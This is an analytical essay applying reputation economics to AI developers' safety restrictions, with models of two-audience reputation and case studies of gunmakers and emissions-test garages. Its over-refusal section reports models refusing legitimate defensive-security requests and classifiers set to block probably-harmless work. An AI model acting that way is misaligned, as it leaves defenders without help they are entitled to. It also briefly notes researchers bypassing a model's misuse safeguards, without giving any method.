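# Audiences that reward AI developers for loosening safety restrictions

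## What is being loosened, and whose opinion counts

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) restrict what their systems will do and make public promises about how carefully they will build and release them. The law requires only part of this. For the rest, people who study the industry often point to reputation. On this view, developers keep their word because breaking it would lead customers to leave, investors to hesitate and governments to step in.

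That reasoning depends on what a developer's audiences want. An audience here is any group whose decisions to buy from, fund, license, insure, regulate or work for a developer depend on what it believes about that developer. Some audiences want fewer restrictions and will pay to get them. Loosening means removing or weakening a restriction, and an audience's response depends a good deal on which restriction the developer loosens.

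### Four kinds of restriction

A content rule limits what a model will say or depict, such as sexual, hateful or political material. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, restricts erotica. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to get it, to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

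A misuse safeguard stops users from getting help with serious harm to others, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens each exchange) diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Two months later Anthropic retrained the classifier, and these diversions fell by about 85% in its tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

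A use limit is a term in a developer's contract or policy that forbids customers certain uses. Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) did not include two uses: mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Department wanted an "any lawful use" clause instead. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own policy forbids it.

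Finally, a safety commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct. Many have the if-then form that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes, in which a model with capability X must have protections Y in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. Anthropic published one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Many readers took it as a firm promise to pause if the protections fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the layout of that rewrite and opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

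These restrictions bind different people. Content rules and misuse safeguards bind whoever is using the model, use limits bind a customer who has signed a contract, and safety commitments bind the developer itself. This probably explains much of why the same audience can want one kind loosened and another tightened. The US government took both positions within four months. In February 2026 the Department of War pressed Anthropic to give up its use limits, which constrained the Department. In June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's misuse safeguards. Those safeguards constrain strangers who might attack American computers. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's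 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Content rules divide people in a similar way. An adult who resents a rule against erotica may, as a parent, want a stricter one for a teenager. In October 2026, a year after Altman's announcement, the child-safety group Common Sense Media criticized OpenAI for protecting teenagers too little. It found that the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

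### What each audience can give or withhold

| Audience | What it can give | What it can withhold or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Subscriptions, attention, recommendations | Cancellation, public complaint, a switch to a rival |
| Corporate customers | Large and lasting contracts | Loss of the contract, stricter terms |
| Defence buyers | Contracts, access to classified work | Exclusion, a label as a security risk |
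| Governments | Permission to sell, favourable rules | Fines, lawsuits, export controls |
| Investors | Capital on good terms | Refusal to fund, pressure on management |
| Advertisers | Revenue from free services | Withdrawal of their advertisements |
| Insurers | Cover against lawsuits and accidents | Higher premiums, exclusions, no cover |

Employees belong on the list too, because a developer needs people with scarce skills who could work elsewhere. Staff, outside advisers and investors all objected to erotica in ChatGPT. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Their objection was commercial, so a bigger upside might have satisfied them.

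The size of an audience's contract can be a poor guide to its power. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using the two Claude models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order stopped all sales of its newest models for more than two weeks, and general access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1. Users have cruder tools, such as public protest. Also in June, users and researchers protested that Anthropic had hidden a Fable 5 safeguard covering the development of advanced language models. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", Fortune (2026) reported, and made the safeguard visible, but did not announce that it would remove it.

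### When a promise enforces itself

Economists have a standard explanation for why a firm might keep a promise that no court enforces. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* presents one version, the Klein-Leffler model, in which a seller maintains quality because buyers who feel cheated will not come back.

Suppose that breaking a promise brings the firm a one-time gain g, and that in every later period the firm loses L because its audiences now think worse of it. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm places on the next period compared with this one. A patient firm has a d close to 1. Seen from today, the losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which comes to d/(1−d) × L. The firm therefore keeps its promise if

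g ≤ d/(1−d) × L.

When d = 0.5, the multiplier d/(1−d) is 1, so any gain larger than one period's loss is enough to tempt the firm. When d = 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so the gain must exceed nine times that loss. A more patient firm's promises are therefore more credible, which is one reason to expect an established company with a long future to behave better than one that may not last the year.

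Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, derive the same condition for players who cooperate until somebody cheats and then punish forever. They say it requires that the other players see the cheating soon enough and that the future matter enough. Their theorem also assumes that cooperation gives every player a higher payoff than punishment does, so L is positive from the start.

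Now let L be negative, so that the audiences, taken together, reward the firm for breaking its promise. The net gain from breach is g − d/(1−d) × L, so a negative L increases it. If g is zero or more, the firm has no reason left to keep the promise. If loosening costs something up front, so that g is negative too, greater patience now makes the firm more likely to break the promise. Suppose a firm must spend 5 to retrain its model and would then earn an extra 1 in every later period. At d = 0.8 the future income is worth 4, so the firm keeps the restriction. At d = 0.9 it is worth 9, so the firm loosens it.

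The arithmetic omits the possibility that a firm will keep a restriction at a loss because its leaders believe in it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this is the company's own account, and the decision may also have earned it some goodwill in Washington.

### Adding up the audiences

No single group decides L. A simple way to write it is as a sum over audiences, each one's leverage multiplied by its reaction:

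L = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Leverage, w, is the income per period that an audience controls. The reaction, r, is the share of that income the audience takes away when it sees the firm loosen its safety restrictions, so r is negative if the audience buys more.

In this invented example, a developer is thinking of dropping a use limit. Its users control 40 million dollars of its income per period and would withdraw a tenth of it, a loss of 4 million. Its corporate customers control 50 million and would also withdraw a tenth, a loss of 5 million. A defence buyer controls 10 million and would increase its spending by 60%, which counts as a loss of −6 million. So, in millions, L = 4 + 5 − 6 = 3. Let the one-time gain from dropping the limit be 10 million, and let d be 0.9. In the next table, only the defence buyer's leverage changes.

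| Defence buyer's leverage | L | Future loss, 9 × L | Net gain from dropping the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 27 | −17 | Keeps the limit |
| 14 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Drops the limit |
| 20 | −3 | −27 | 37 | Drops the limit |

L changes sign when the defence buyer's leverage passes 15. This happens because that buyer has become a bigger part of the business, while everyone's opinion of the use limit stays the same.

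The firm also drops the limit at a leverage of 14, but for a different reason. L is still positive there, so being seen to loosen costs the firm money, but less than the one-time gain. A more patient firm, with d = 0.95, would multiply L by 19, face a future loss of 11.4 and keep the limit. At a leverage of 20, more patience makes dropping the limit more attractive. An observer who sees a developer loosen something therefore can't tell from the act alone whether reputation discouraged it too weakly or encouraged it.

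Inversion occurs when a developer gains more than it loses by being seen to loosen a restriction, meaning that L is below zero. Each kind of restriction has its own L because the same audiences react differently to each. Suppose the invented developer, with the defence buyer's leverage at 20, considers weakening its misuse safeguards. Users, tired of refusals, would spend a tenth more (−4). Corporate customers, worried about attacks on their own systems, would withdraw a fifth of their business (+10), and the defence buyer would withdraw three tenths (+6). L is therefore +12. The inversion is partial because this developer's audiences reward it for loosening use limits but punish it for loosening misuse safeguards. It would be complete if L were negative for all four kinds of restriction.

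The sum assumes that audiences react independently, but they respond to each other. Investors watch customers, and a government that labels a supplier a security risk may scare away companies that had no objection to the supplier themselves. The sum also takes each reaction as given, whereas formal models with two audiences derive it from what each group believes about the firm.

### Why loosening can be right

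The sign of L does not indicate whether a restriction was good. Some restrictions do harm, and everyone benefits when an audience rewards a developer for removing one of them.

The clearest cases involve over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, and 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off a system's weak points). Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers so often make the same claim. These figures count vague and evasive answers as well as flat refusals. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are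 out of date, but restrictions meant to stop attackers still block some defenders. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. As Campbell and colleagues point out, attackers can turn to models without such restrictions, so the inconvenience falls mostly on defenders.

People disagree about what content rules should allow, and no test settles whether an adult should be able to get erotica from a chatbot, but practical facts still matter. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages got about one in ten wrong, The Next Web reported, so a loosening meant for adults would have reached some children. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out.

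Use limits raise the question of who has the authority to set them. Elected governments claim the right to set military policy, and Amodei conceded that the Department of War, "not private companies", makes military decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On that account, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who gets to rule them out. Amodei answered that the law lags behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, he said, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

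There is a case for loosening even safety commitments, though this seems the hardest kind of loosening to defend. When Anthropic (2026) dropped a safety pledge, it blamed ambiguous tests of dangerous capabilities, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Williams and Freund accept much of this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They argue that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind its rivals, or kept the pledge and used an escape clause that already let it relax its protections if competitors did not match them. They prefer its decision to drop the pledge openly, and note that Anthropic left its existing protections in place.

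They also see a drawback. The pledge had "raised the reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate protections, and a published report admitting high risk will not provoke the same reaction. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. If that view spreads, L moves towards zero for safety commitments at every company, because people who never believed a promise have little reason to punish anyone for breaking it.

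## How reputation works when two audiences want opposite things

When a developer loosens a safety restriction, an audience's reaction depends on what it expects the developer to do next. Two audiences can expect different things because each may have seen a different part of the developer's conduct. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models this situation. In the model, reputation makes its owner better off when both audiences see everything (common observation) and worse off when each sees only the part directed at it (separate observation). The journal version (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) keeps both results, but there the gain under common observation comes "in the long run".

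### A manager with two directors

Their example is a manager who answers to a finance director and a marketing director. In every period the manager completes two projects, each of which can be a finance project, a marketing project or a mixture. The manager is permanently either finance-minded or marketing-minded, and the directors can't see which. The next table gives the worth and cost of a single project, where m is between 0 and 1 and C is at least as large as c.

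| Project | Worth to finance director | Worth to marketing director | Cost to finance-minded manager | Cost to marketing-minded manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Mixed | m | m | c | c |
| Marketing | 0 | 1 | C | 0 |

Each director pays in advance what it expects the two projects to be worth to it. Extra effort today can therefore change only what the directors expect from tomorrow on, not today's pay.

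Both directors see both projects under common observation. Under separate observation, the finance director sees one and the marketing director sees the other, which causes problems because each still cares about both. An AI developer is in a similar position if it sells to a cautious customer and a permissive one, and if its staff and methods make one kind of model, strict or loose, easier for it to build.

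An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that the directors correctly expect and that neither type of manager gains by deviating from. Bar-Isaac and Deb consider patterns in which the manager does not randomise and responds only to the directors' current beliefs. Six such patterns are conceivable, and the table shows which are equilibria when m = 0.8, c = 0.2, C = 0.5 and d = 0.9, where d is the weight on the next period.

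| What the manager does | Payoff per period | Separate observation | Common observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type does its easy projects | 2 | No (needs C ≥ 2d/(1−d) = 18) | Yes, always |
| Both types do two mixed projects (compromise) | 4m − 2c = 2.8 | Never | Yes (needs c ≤ d(2m−1) = 0.54) |
| Both types do one mixed project and one for a particular director | 1.9 or 2.4, depending on type | Never | No (needs c + C ≤ 0.54) |
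| Both types give each director its favourite (catering to both) | 2 − C = 1.5 | Yes (needs C ≤ d) | Never |
| Both types please one director on the project it sees, and do the easy project for the other | 1.5 or 2, depending on type | No (needs C ≥ 9 and C below 1.8) | Never |
| Both types do two projects for the same director | – | Never | Never |

A manager who works for a single period makes no effort, so each director expects the easy projects. If the directors think the manager is finance-minded with probability λ, the finance director pays 2λ and the marketing director pays 2(1−λ), so the manager earns 2 whatever λ is.

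### Why compromise needs both directors to see

Compromise pays best. Each director expects two mixed projects and pays 1.6, so the manager collects 3.2, spends 0.4 on effort and keeps 2.8.

A finance-minded manager could save the 0.4 by doing two finance projects today. Both directors would notice. From then on the finance director would pay 2 and the marketing director nothing, which leaves the manager 0.8 worse off in every later period. This is the same comparison that a firm makes when it considers breaking a promise, with a one-time gain g of 0.4 and a later loss L of 0.8. The manager keeps compromising if

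0.4 ≤ d/(1−d) × 0.8,

which holds when d is at least one third. In symbols the condition is d ≥ c/(2m−1).

The value of a mixed project matters as much as the manager's patience. The denominator, 2m − 1, is positive only if each director values a mixed project more than half as much as its favourite. With c at 0.2, the patience threshold reaches 1 when m falls to 0.6, and no manager is that patient. Some restrictions on AI probably have no compromise that both sides would value so highly. A defence buyer who wants a model for any lawful use may get little from one that permits most lawful uses.

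Now suppose each director sees only one project and both expect compromise. The finance-minded manager does a finance project where only the finance director will see it. This saves 0.2, and the finance director, now expecting finance work throughout, raises its payment from 1.6 to 2. The marketing director sees only a mixed project and still pays 1.6. After the cost of that mixed project, the manager earns 3.4 a period instead of 2.8. A marketing-minded manager can gain the same way with the marketing director, so neither director can expect compromise.

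Honest specialisation also fails. If the directors expected managers to do only easy projects, a finance-minded manager could do one marketing project for the marketing director, at a cost of 0.5, and then collect 2 a period from each director. The extra 2 a period is worth 18 at d = 0.9, so only a cost of 18 or more would deter the manager.

Only catering remains. Each director gets its favourite on the project it sees, correctly suspects that the other project is the opposite, and pays 1. The manager collects 2 and spends 0.5 on the disagreeable project, which leaves 1.5. Stopping would save 0.5 today, but one director would then stop paying, leaving the manager with 1 a period from then on. That future loss of 0.5 a period is worth 4.5 today, so the manager keeps catering, at a cost that brings in no extra income.

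An AI developer in this trap would loosen whatever its permissive customers can see if it finds strictness easy, and tighten whatever its cautious customers can see if it finds permissiveness easy. Reputation therefore causes some loosening even though it doesn't reward loosening in itself.

Common observation makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, easy projects and compromise are both equilibria, and the manager earns 2 if the directors expect easy projects. The payoffs also count only the manager and the directors, so a compromise that suits a developer and two customers can still harm someone whose computers are attacked with the model's help.

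Bar-Isaac and Deb prove that under separate observation, compromise can last only a finite number of periods, even with randomisation. If each director sees the other's project some of the time, the outcome is a mixture of the separate and common observation cases. A known end date matters more. In a two-period version, compromise fails even under common observation, because nobody makes an effort in the last period, so there is no future compromise to protect.

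The directors also stop learning once they feel certain of the manager's type, which is why one marketing project has such a large effect. Bar-Isaac and Deb concede that this may look unappealing in practice. In an earlier draft, *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2012), they report broadly similar results when inconsistent behaviour makes a director reconsider.

### Giving up one of the audiences

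A manager who can't get both directors to see everything may do better to take pay from only one. Who pays the manager is easier to check than the content of every project. A finance-minded manager who picks the finance director reveals their type by that choice, loses nothing by doing finance projects, and earns 2 instead of 1.5.

The choice is riskier for a manager who must make it before learning their own type. If λ is the chance that they turn out to be finance-minded, serving only the finance director gives an average payoff of 2λ + (1−λ)(1−C). This is better than catering to both if λ exceeds 1/(1+C), which is two thirds here. At λ = 0.8, the average payoff from serving only the finance director is 1.7.

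For an AI developer, the remedy is to turn down one side's money altogether, because neither side can check a promise to treat both alike. This is not a case for restrictions, since a developer comfortable with few of them could just as well give up its cautious customers.

### When more of a reputation earns less

With a single audience that likes quality, a better reputation always earns more. A companion paper, *What is a good reputation?* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014), argues that this does not hold when audiences differ. The reward can rise and then fall as a reputation moves in one direction, and it is not obvious what a "good" reputation is.

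This example simplifies one in the 2012 draft by leaving out uncertainty about the product. A seller faces two buyers, whose ideal products sit at +1 and −1 on a line. Each buyer values a product at V minus the square of its distance from their ideal. The seller charges one price and chooses whether to serve one buyer or both. The seller's income at each product position looks like this (positions below zero mirror those above).

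| Position the buyers believe in | Income when V = 3 | Income when V = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

When V is 3, both buyers will accept a product halfway between what they each want, so a seller earns the most at the midpoint, 0.5. When V is 1.5, the halfway product doesn't appeal much to either buyer, and a seller at 0.5 would earn more by moving to either 0 or 1.

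Which way reputation pushes a firm therefore depends on how people already see it. Bar-Isaac and Deb mention Marlboro, which Philip Morris first sold to women as "Mild as May" and later advertised with a cowboy. A developer seen as very strict might gain from loosening a content rule, while a notoriously lax rival might gain from tightening the same rule. L, the developer's loss from being seen to loosen, would then be negative for the strict developer and positive for the lax one, even if both faced the same audiences.

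### Certifiers that are too accurate to make money

In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, Bouvard and Levy (2013) found a hump of this sort in the market for quality certificates. Sellers know whether their products are good or bad, but buyers don't. The certifier passes every good product and catches a bad one with some probability. It charges the same fee in advance whether or not the product passes, so it has no direct reason to be lenient.

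Good sellers like an accurate certifier because buyers pay more for a product whose certificate they trust. Bad sellers also want the certificate to be valuable, but they need some chance of getting it. The following example is invented but follows Bouvard and Levy's equations. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sellers have a good product. Buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at nothing, and the certifier's fee is 0.3. The good sellers' own valuations of their products are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

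| Share of bad products caught | Price with a certificate | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| 62.5% | 0.80 | 200 | 133 | 333 |
| 68% | 0.94 | 255 | 53 | 308 |

The certifier earns most when buyers and sellers believe it catches about five in eight bad products. Beyond that level, it loses bad sellers faster than it gains good ones. A certifier with a reputation below that level works harder to improve it. If people think it is more accurate than that, it spends money to make its checks worse, so that future bad sellers will think they have a chance of passing. Greater accuracy would always be better for society, because only sales of good products create value.

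The hump in profit depends on how many sellers enter and leave as accuracy changes. In the version published in 2018, Bouvard and Levy state only that profit "can be" hump-shaped.

Competition between certifiers can make certification more or less accurate. If a seller can use only one certifier, good sellers go to the more accurate one and bad sellers have to follow them, so a certifier has less reason to lower its accuracy. If sellers collect certificates from two certifiers, the two share customers. Each then prefers to be less accurate than a monopolist would, because the other's checks already deter bad sellers.

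Bouvard and Levy (2020) later extended the idea in *Horizontal Reputation and Strategic Audience Management* to a decision maker who faces many people with different biases. The best reputation again lies between the extremes, and the decision maker moves towards it. There are two equilibria, one with moderate moves and one with overreactions, which can make total welfare lower than if reputation didn't exist. They suggest that handing decisions to a third party with different objectives can help.

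### Private reputations and private talk

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, modeled a credit rating agency with two reputations, a public one for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among the companies whose debt it rates. When there are few such companies, the agency may inflate its ratings to build both reputations at once. Frenkel uses this to explain why ratings were inflated for mortgage-backed securities in particular before the 2008 financial crisis.

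The small number of issuers seems to matter a lot, because an issuer that keeps coming back can learn things about a rating agency that investors never find out. A large buyer of AI that negotiates its contract in private has a similar advantage over the public, which sees a published policy and perhaps a press release.

Developers also make claims to their audiences, and can make false ones as easily as true ones. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied when two listeners can believe a speaker's unverifiable statements, made in private or in public. In an invented example, a strict developer gains 3 if a cautious customer learns the truth about it and loses 1 if a permissive customer does. A loose developer gains 3 if the permissive customer learns the truth and loses 1 if the cautious customer does. In private, each developer would lie to the customer who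 dislikes the truth, so neither customer can trust a private assurance. If the developer must tell both customers the same thing in public, telling the truth brings it 3 − 1 = 2 more than lying, so both can believe the statement.

A second audience can also make a developer less honest. A developer that would tell a cautious customer the truth in private may distort it when a more valuable customer who wants looser restrictions is listening. So how much readers can learn from a published safety policy depends partly on who else will read it.

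Bar-Isaac and Deb point out that conduct is harder to ignore than cheap talk, so the manager in their model can gain by giving up an audience altogether. With cheap talk, a speaker never gains by keeping silent, because listeners can always ignore what they hear.

### Honesty as a scarce good

This does not explain why one firm would protect a reputation for strictness while a similar firm sells leniency. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models two groups of financial auditors with the same skills, one of which starts with a reputation for honesty. Under some conditions, the market settles into two tiers. Reputable auditors refuse bribes from clients because they have a reputation to lose, and they charge higher fees for their honesty. Disreputable auditors accept bribes because they would not earn a good reputation even if they kept refusing.

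As the share of honest auditors grows, the extra fee they earn for honesty eventually shrinks, and so does their reason to refuse bribes. Above a certain share, the two-tier market can't exist at all. That threshold is higher when auditors are more independent. McLennan and Park conclude that new entrants to the honest end of the market may undermine the reputations that keep auditors there honest.

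For AI, the lower tier is more worrying. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, some observers decided that no developer's safety commitments mean anything. If customers come to agree, every developer will be in the position of the disreputable auditor, who earns no credit for refusing to loosen standards for profit. The finding about scarcity applies less well to AI, because a developer that keeps a misuse safeguard protects people who aren't its customers, and the value of that protection to them doesn't fall when a rival does the same.

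### Harm from a single audience

Economists already used the phrase "bad reputation" for a different problem, which can arise with only one audience. The standard papers are Morris (2001) and Ely and Välimäki (2003). As Bar-Isaac and Deb describe the problem, an expert has private information about what the situation calls for, and the audience can't tell whether the expert responded to it properly. The expert is then tempted to do whatever looks good, even when it's the wrong choice.

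Ely and Välimäki give the example of a car mechanic. Dishonest mechanics recommend a new engine whatever the fault, so an honest mechanic who wants to look honest avoids recommending one even to a customer who needs it. Customers work this out and stop coming. Concern for reputation can also encourage risk-taking. Deb, Mitchell and Pai describe a politician who, to look competent, adopts risky policies that are unlikely to work.

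One cause of over-refusal might be developers' concern for their reputation with regulators. A developer whose model correctly answers an alarming but harmless question can look careless to a regulator who doesn't know the question was harmless, while refusing looks responsible. If enough questions are like this, the model ends up refusing people whom even the regulator would have wanted it to help.

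The two problems have different solutions. Bar-Isaac and Deb's manager suffers because each director sees only some of the projects, so showing both directors every project helps. Ely and Välimäki's customers already see the repair, so they would need to know what was wrong with the car.

### How far the models fit AI developers

Managers in the model never change type, but a developer's type changes as it hires, replaces its leaders and takes money from new backers. This makes its promises less reliable, because a developer that finds strictness easy this year may not next year. It may also give the developer a reason to protect its reputation for longer. Bar-Isaac and Deb's manager makes no effort once the directors are certain of the manager's type, but Bar-Isaac and Deb cite other models in which the chance of a change keeps an audience uncertain, so the incentive to make an effort lasts.

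A developer can also influence its own costs. Under separate observation, the manager would prefer the disagreeable project to be very expensive, since nobody would then expect catering. A developer might try something similar by making it hard for itself to build a permissive version of its model. With the numbers used here, the cost would have to be at least 18, or nine times what the manager earns in one-shot play. That would be hard to achieve with a technical obstacle.

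The assumption that each audience cares about conduct directed at the other seems to matter most. Bar-Isaac and Deb also consider audiences that reward only the conduct directed at them. With the same numbers, catering to both would still bring 1.5, but compromise would bring only 2m − 2c = 1.2 and the easy projects only 1. Catering goes from the worst of the three outcomes to the best, and it can persist even when everyone sees all the conduct.

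Restrictions on AI models probably divide by whether one audience cares what the developer offers another. Someone who wants fewer content rules has little reason to mind what a bank's chatbot will say, so a developer can please both that person and the bank, for instance with separate versions of its model. A company that fears cyberattacks does care what strangers can get from the same developer, so audiences conflict more sharply over misuse safeguards. The division isn't clean, since OpenAI's staff and investors objected to erotica that they would never have had to read.

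Audiences also differ in how much they matter to a developer. The 2012 draft allows for this by multiplying one audience's payments by a weight α between 0 and 1. Repeating the calculation for compromise under common observation with that weight gives

c ≤ d(m(1+α) − 1),

which is the earlier condition when α is 1. With m = 0.8, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, compromise survives only if α is at least about 0.53. Once the weaker audience counts for half as much as the stronger one or less, no amount of patience saves it. A developer that earns most of its money from one side should therefore drift towards that side even if everyone can see what it is doing.

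An audience with a small budget may still hold a veto. If a manager needs both directors' approval for a promotion, pleasing only one is worth little. To represent this, Bar-Isaac and Deb add γ√(w₁w₂) to the manager's payoff in their two-period version, where w₁ and w₂ are the two directors' payments and γ measures how much the manager needs both. With this term, compromise survives under common observation, although it fails in the plain two-period version. If the directors start out evenly unsure of the manager's type and c is 0.2, a γ of 0.4 is enough to sustain compromise.

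A manager can still choose a mixed project even if neither director values it, because the manager wants to keep both of them guessing. A developer that needs both a government's permission to sell and its customers' trust might stay vague about its safety restrictions for the same reason.

Governments can do more than refuse to pay. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, an unhappy audience can at worst pay nothing, whereas the export controls of June 2026 stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models to anyone. Suppose the neglected audience can impose a penalty K in every period. Serving only the other audience then yields 2 − K, which beats catering to both only if K is below 0.5. A government that can impose a larger penalty can therefore keep a developer from serving only the other audience.

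Such a penalty does less to hold a compromise together. If a government that wants looser models penalises developers it believes to be strict, a strict developer that abandons the compromise loses 0.8 + K a period instead of 0.8. A loose developer still loses only 0.8, because the government doesn't penalise it, so the penalty gives it no further reason to keep to the compromise.

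## Industries in which customers rewarded leniency

Customers who want fewer restrictions can, in theory, punish a firm for being strict. Gun owners, drivers, corporate borrowers and polluting factories have all done so or come close, and economists have measured the results in three of the four cases.

### Gun owners and Smith & Wesson

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest gunmaker in the United States, faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities seeking compensation for gun violence. President Clinton had said that his administration could support a class action by about 3,200 public housing authorities, according to the Treasury Department. On March 17 the company settled. It promised to fit locks to all its guns and to put "smart gun" technology in new handgun designs, according to HUD (2000), the federal housing department. Dealers would have to watch for people buying guns on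 someone else's behalf, and new designs would not accept large magazines. In return, 15 cities agreed to drop the company from their lawsuits, according to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history of the deal by the campaign site Smoking Gun.

Three days later, the chief lobbyist of the National Rifle Association (NRA) called it "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). A boycott followed. *Smoking Gun* blames the NRA for starting it, but according to *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, other gun groups organized it. By the end of March, one of the country's largest gun wholesalers had stopped carrying the company's handguns.

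Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40% in a year, according to Smoking Gun. In Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001), a company spokesman put the fall at roughly half. The company laid off about 125 workers, and Ed Shultz, the chief executive who had negotiated the deal, lost his job. In May 2001 its British owner sold the company for $15 million, after paying more than $100 million for it in 1987.

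The boycott probably didn't cause all of Smith & Wesson's decline. Gun sales were falling across the industry, as ABC News reported in *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, and the remaining lawsuits probably lowered the company's sale price. But the slump doesn't explain why, within months of the agreement, its rival Sturm, Ruger overtook it in the number of handguns sold.

Smith & Wesson thought it had conceded little. In April 2000 it published its own reading of its agreement with the government, in which most of the terms matched what it already did, according to the Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). Dealers had to apply the new rules only to Smith & Wesson's guns, though many people had assumed the rules covered everything in the shop. Customers seem to have punished the company more for siding with the government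 than for any change in its products. Gun Owners of America, in *Smith & Wesson*, complained of lawyers who had "sold the rest of the firearms industry out".

The same group noted that the government contracts the company was counting on never came. The audience that favored leniency withdrew its money at once, while the one that favored restrictions offered little beyond relief from some lawsuits. Glock, another gunmaker, considered a similar settlement and refused within days. Andrew Cuomo, who led the talks as housing secretary, later wrote that the other manufacturers preferred to wait for the presidential election because they expected George W. Bush to give them legal immunity.

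Nobody enforced Smith & Wesson's Clinton-era gun safety agreement. The Bush administration abandoned it, and the company eventually broke its pledge in order to increase its profits, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*.

### Drivers who don't come back

Most customers who want leniency go somewhere else next time rather than organize a boycott. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines this behaviour in New York State, where private garages test cars for excess pollution. It analyses about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

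New York State fixes the price of a car test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage therefore can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can offer them a pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

A garage earns far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test fee. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages keep about half of that as gross profit. About 42% of cars normally return, so an 11% drop in that rate means a garage loses roughly one in 20 of the drivers it fails. If each would have spent $2,200 there, the garage loses an average of about $50 a year in gross profit for every car it fails, nearly twice the higher test fee. A failure brings some repair work straight away, but the driver can take the car elsewhere for a second opinion.

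Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. The next table shows the change in the pass rate for each extra garage within 0.2 miles, adjusted for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood.

| Group | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All garages | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
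| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |

These numbers look small because 93% of cars pass anyway. Each extra competitor nearby turns a little over one in 100 failures into a pass, which adds up to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The first competitor has the largest effect, about three times the average.

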